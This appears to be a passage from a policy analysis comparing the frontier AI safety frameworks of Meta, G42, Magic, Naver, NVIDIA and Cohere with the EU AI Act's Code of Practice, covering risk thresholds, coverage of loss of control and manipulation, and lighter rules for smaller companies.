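Meta (2025) started with the disasters it wanted to prevent. For each one, its *Frontier AI Framework* describes at least one attack and gives examples of the abilities a model would need to carry it out. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched company network, finds sensitive data and steals it or demands a ransom, for much less than criminals charge for such services. Meta did not publish the detailed steps, but its scenarios were still more complete than those of xAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and they were the part of its framework that came closest to the Code.

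Meta promised not to release a model that gave "significant uplift" towards one of these attacks until safeguards had reduced the risk. It would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack if it could not mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" weakens this otherwise firm rule, because Meta defines it to mean that the attack would not happen without this particular model. The rule therefore doesn't apply if a competitor has already released an equally capable model. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could end up lowering their standards together.

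Meta could also change the test after a model had failed it. It would pause development and look for other obstacles between the attack and the disaster. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model could then drop to the lower threshold. The obstacles might be real, but Meta would be looking for them when it had a strong reason to find some.

The clearest gap in Meta's framework was that it left out loss of control. Meta also planned to keep publishing the weights of its models. The Code may require a company to withdraw a model whose risks become unacceptable, but a company cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

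A later version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control and replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute". Meta now promises public reports on its frontier releases that describe how testers drew out a model's abilities and what access outside evaluators had. It also promises its head of risk assessment enough staff, money and computing power, a commitment that xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had not made in 2025. The framework still does not include manipulation among its main risks.

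The Abu Dhabi company G42 set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, along with four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security. Its second security level includes access controls and simulated attacks, and the third adds encryption and requires more than one person to authorise access. This is close to the outline of safeguards for each risk tier that the Code calls for. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) reported that G42 had also named the members of its governance board and planned internal audits and yearly external reviews.

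SaferAI gave G42's framework high marks, including 90% for stating how much protection G42's models needed, but these marks warrant some caution because SaferAI helped develop the framework. The framework's clearest gap was that G42 listed autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions" to the risks it covered.

Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, relied on benchmark scores. This brought it closest to the Code's requirement for measurable tiers, since a test score leaves less room for argument than "meaningful uplift" does. But the Code requires tiers for each of the four specified risks, and the clearest weakness of Magic's approach is that general scores don't necessarily measure those risks. A high programming score might be an early sign of hacking ability, but it is little evidence of whether a model can manipulate voters.

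The South Korean internet company Naver published its framework in June 2024, well before most of the others. Naver (2024) divided severe risks into loss of control and misuse, and planned to test its most capable systems for loss of control every three months, twice as often as Microsoft. It would test sooner if performance, estimated roughly from training computation, increased sixfold. A company that tested after each doubling of computation, as in the Code's example, would run two tests before reaching a sixfold increase.

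Naver's framework matched the Code most closely on regular testing. Naver also gave its board, or the board's risk committee, the final decision on risks. The framework's plainest gap was security, since it contains nothing about protecting a model's weights from theft. Naver also sorted models by whether their need for safeguards was "low" or "high" without defining either word.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) assigns responsibility more clearly, with separate layers for carrying out the rules, supporting the work and overseeing it. But it concentrates on the safety of Naver's services and no longer has a category for loss of control. Unlike Meta, Naver has moved further from the Code on this risk.

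### Which gaps did they share?

Magic's policy aside, the frameworks covered the four specified risks as follows:

| | Cohere | NVIDIA | G42 | Naver | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | No | Yes | Biological only | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical |
| Cyber offence | Malware only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | Possible addition | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Possible addition | No | Scams only |

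NVIDIA's entry for manipulation is the most surprising, because xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all left this risk out. NVIDIA listed influence operations, disinformation and the erosion of democratic values, and suggested public benchmarks for measuring a model's tendency to produce false or misleading content. Those benchmarks were a start, though they do not measure whether a model can change people's minds. NVIDIA's framework applied from August 2025, so the company could have read the final Code before finishing it. The other four frameworks in the table appeared before the final Code.

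Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, even at companies that named it as a risk. Companies typically described research they hoped to do.

The frameworks of Cohere, NVIDIA, Naver and Meta share several other gaps with those of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. None of the seven companies forecast when its models would reach the next level of danger, set a specific safety margin or gave a deadline for reporting a serious incident to a regulator. Nor did any of them promise independent tests of every frontier model for each risk. Cohere wrote that its red-teaming "may" include outsiders, and Meta involved outside experts "where appropriate".

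Most of these gaps reflect the Seoul commitments, which did not ask for forecasts or deadlines for incident reports. Companies rarely volunteered them.

### Did the gaps have any legal effect?

Cohere is on the European Commission's list of signatories, while NVIDIA, G42, Naver, Magic and Meta are not. Those five still have the same legal duties as signatories if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

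The frameworks do not show which of the six companies have such a model. Cohere, NVIDIA, Naver and Meta did not state in theirs how much computation their models took to train. NVIDIA wrote that it was not developing any frontier models, but it used the term only for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, whereas the Act also covers models that match them. Meta is the clearest candidate, because its framework covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, which is almost the Act's test. If a company has no such model on the EU market, the gaps in its framework have no effect under the Act's systemic-risk rules for now.

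The same reasoning applies to signatories that had not published a framework. Fifteen of the 21 companies that signed all three chapters of the code are missing from METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. Mistral AI is one of them, although it had also promised a framework in Seoul. IBM is another, but METR noted in its March edition that IBM had published a similar document.

A company that signs the Code must write a framework only if one of its models carries systemic risk. If Mistral has such a model, it must give the AI Office a framework, but the public might see only a summary or nothing. Mistral's lack of a public framework may therefore break the promise made in Seoul without breaking the Code.

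### What are the lighter rules for smaller companies?

Article 56(5) of the AI Act requires reporting commitments under a code of practice to reflect differences in companies' size and capacity. The Code therefore allows simpler ways of complying, and small and medium-sized companies, as well as slightly larger "small mid-caps", may be exempt from some reporting commitments. The AI Office may also help these companies with demanding tasks such as model evaluations, and they can assign oversight of risk to one board member instead of a committee.

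In general, the EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 50 million or a balance sheet of at most EUR 43 million. NVIDIA and Meta are far too large to qualify, but a start-up such as Magic might.

The allowances make compliance easier without removing the main duties. Article 55 has no exemption for small companies, so a start-up with 50 employees and a model that carries systemic risk would have the same four duties as a large company. A small team with enough computing power can train a very dangerous model.
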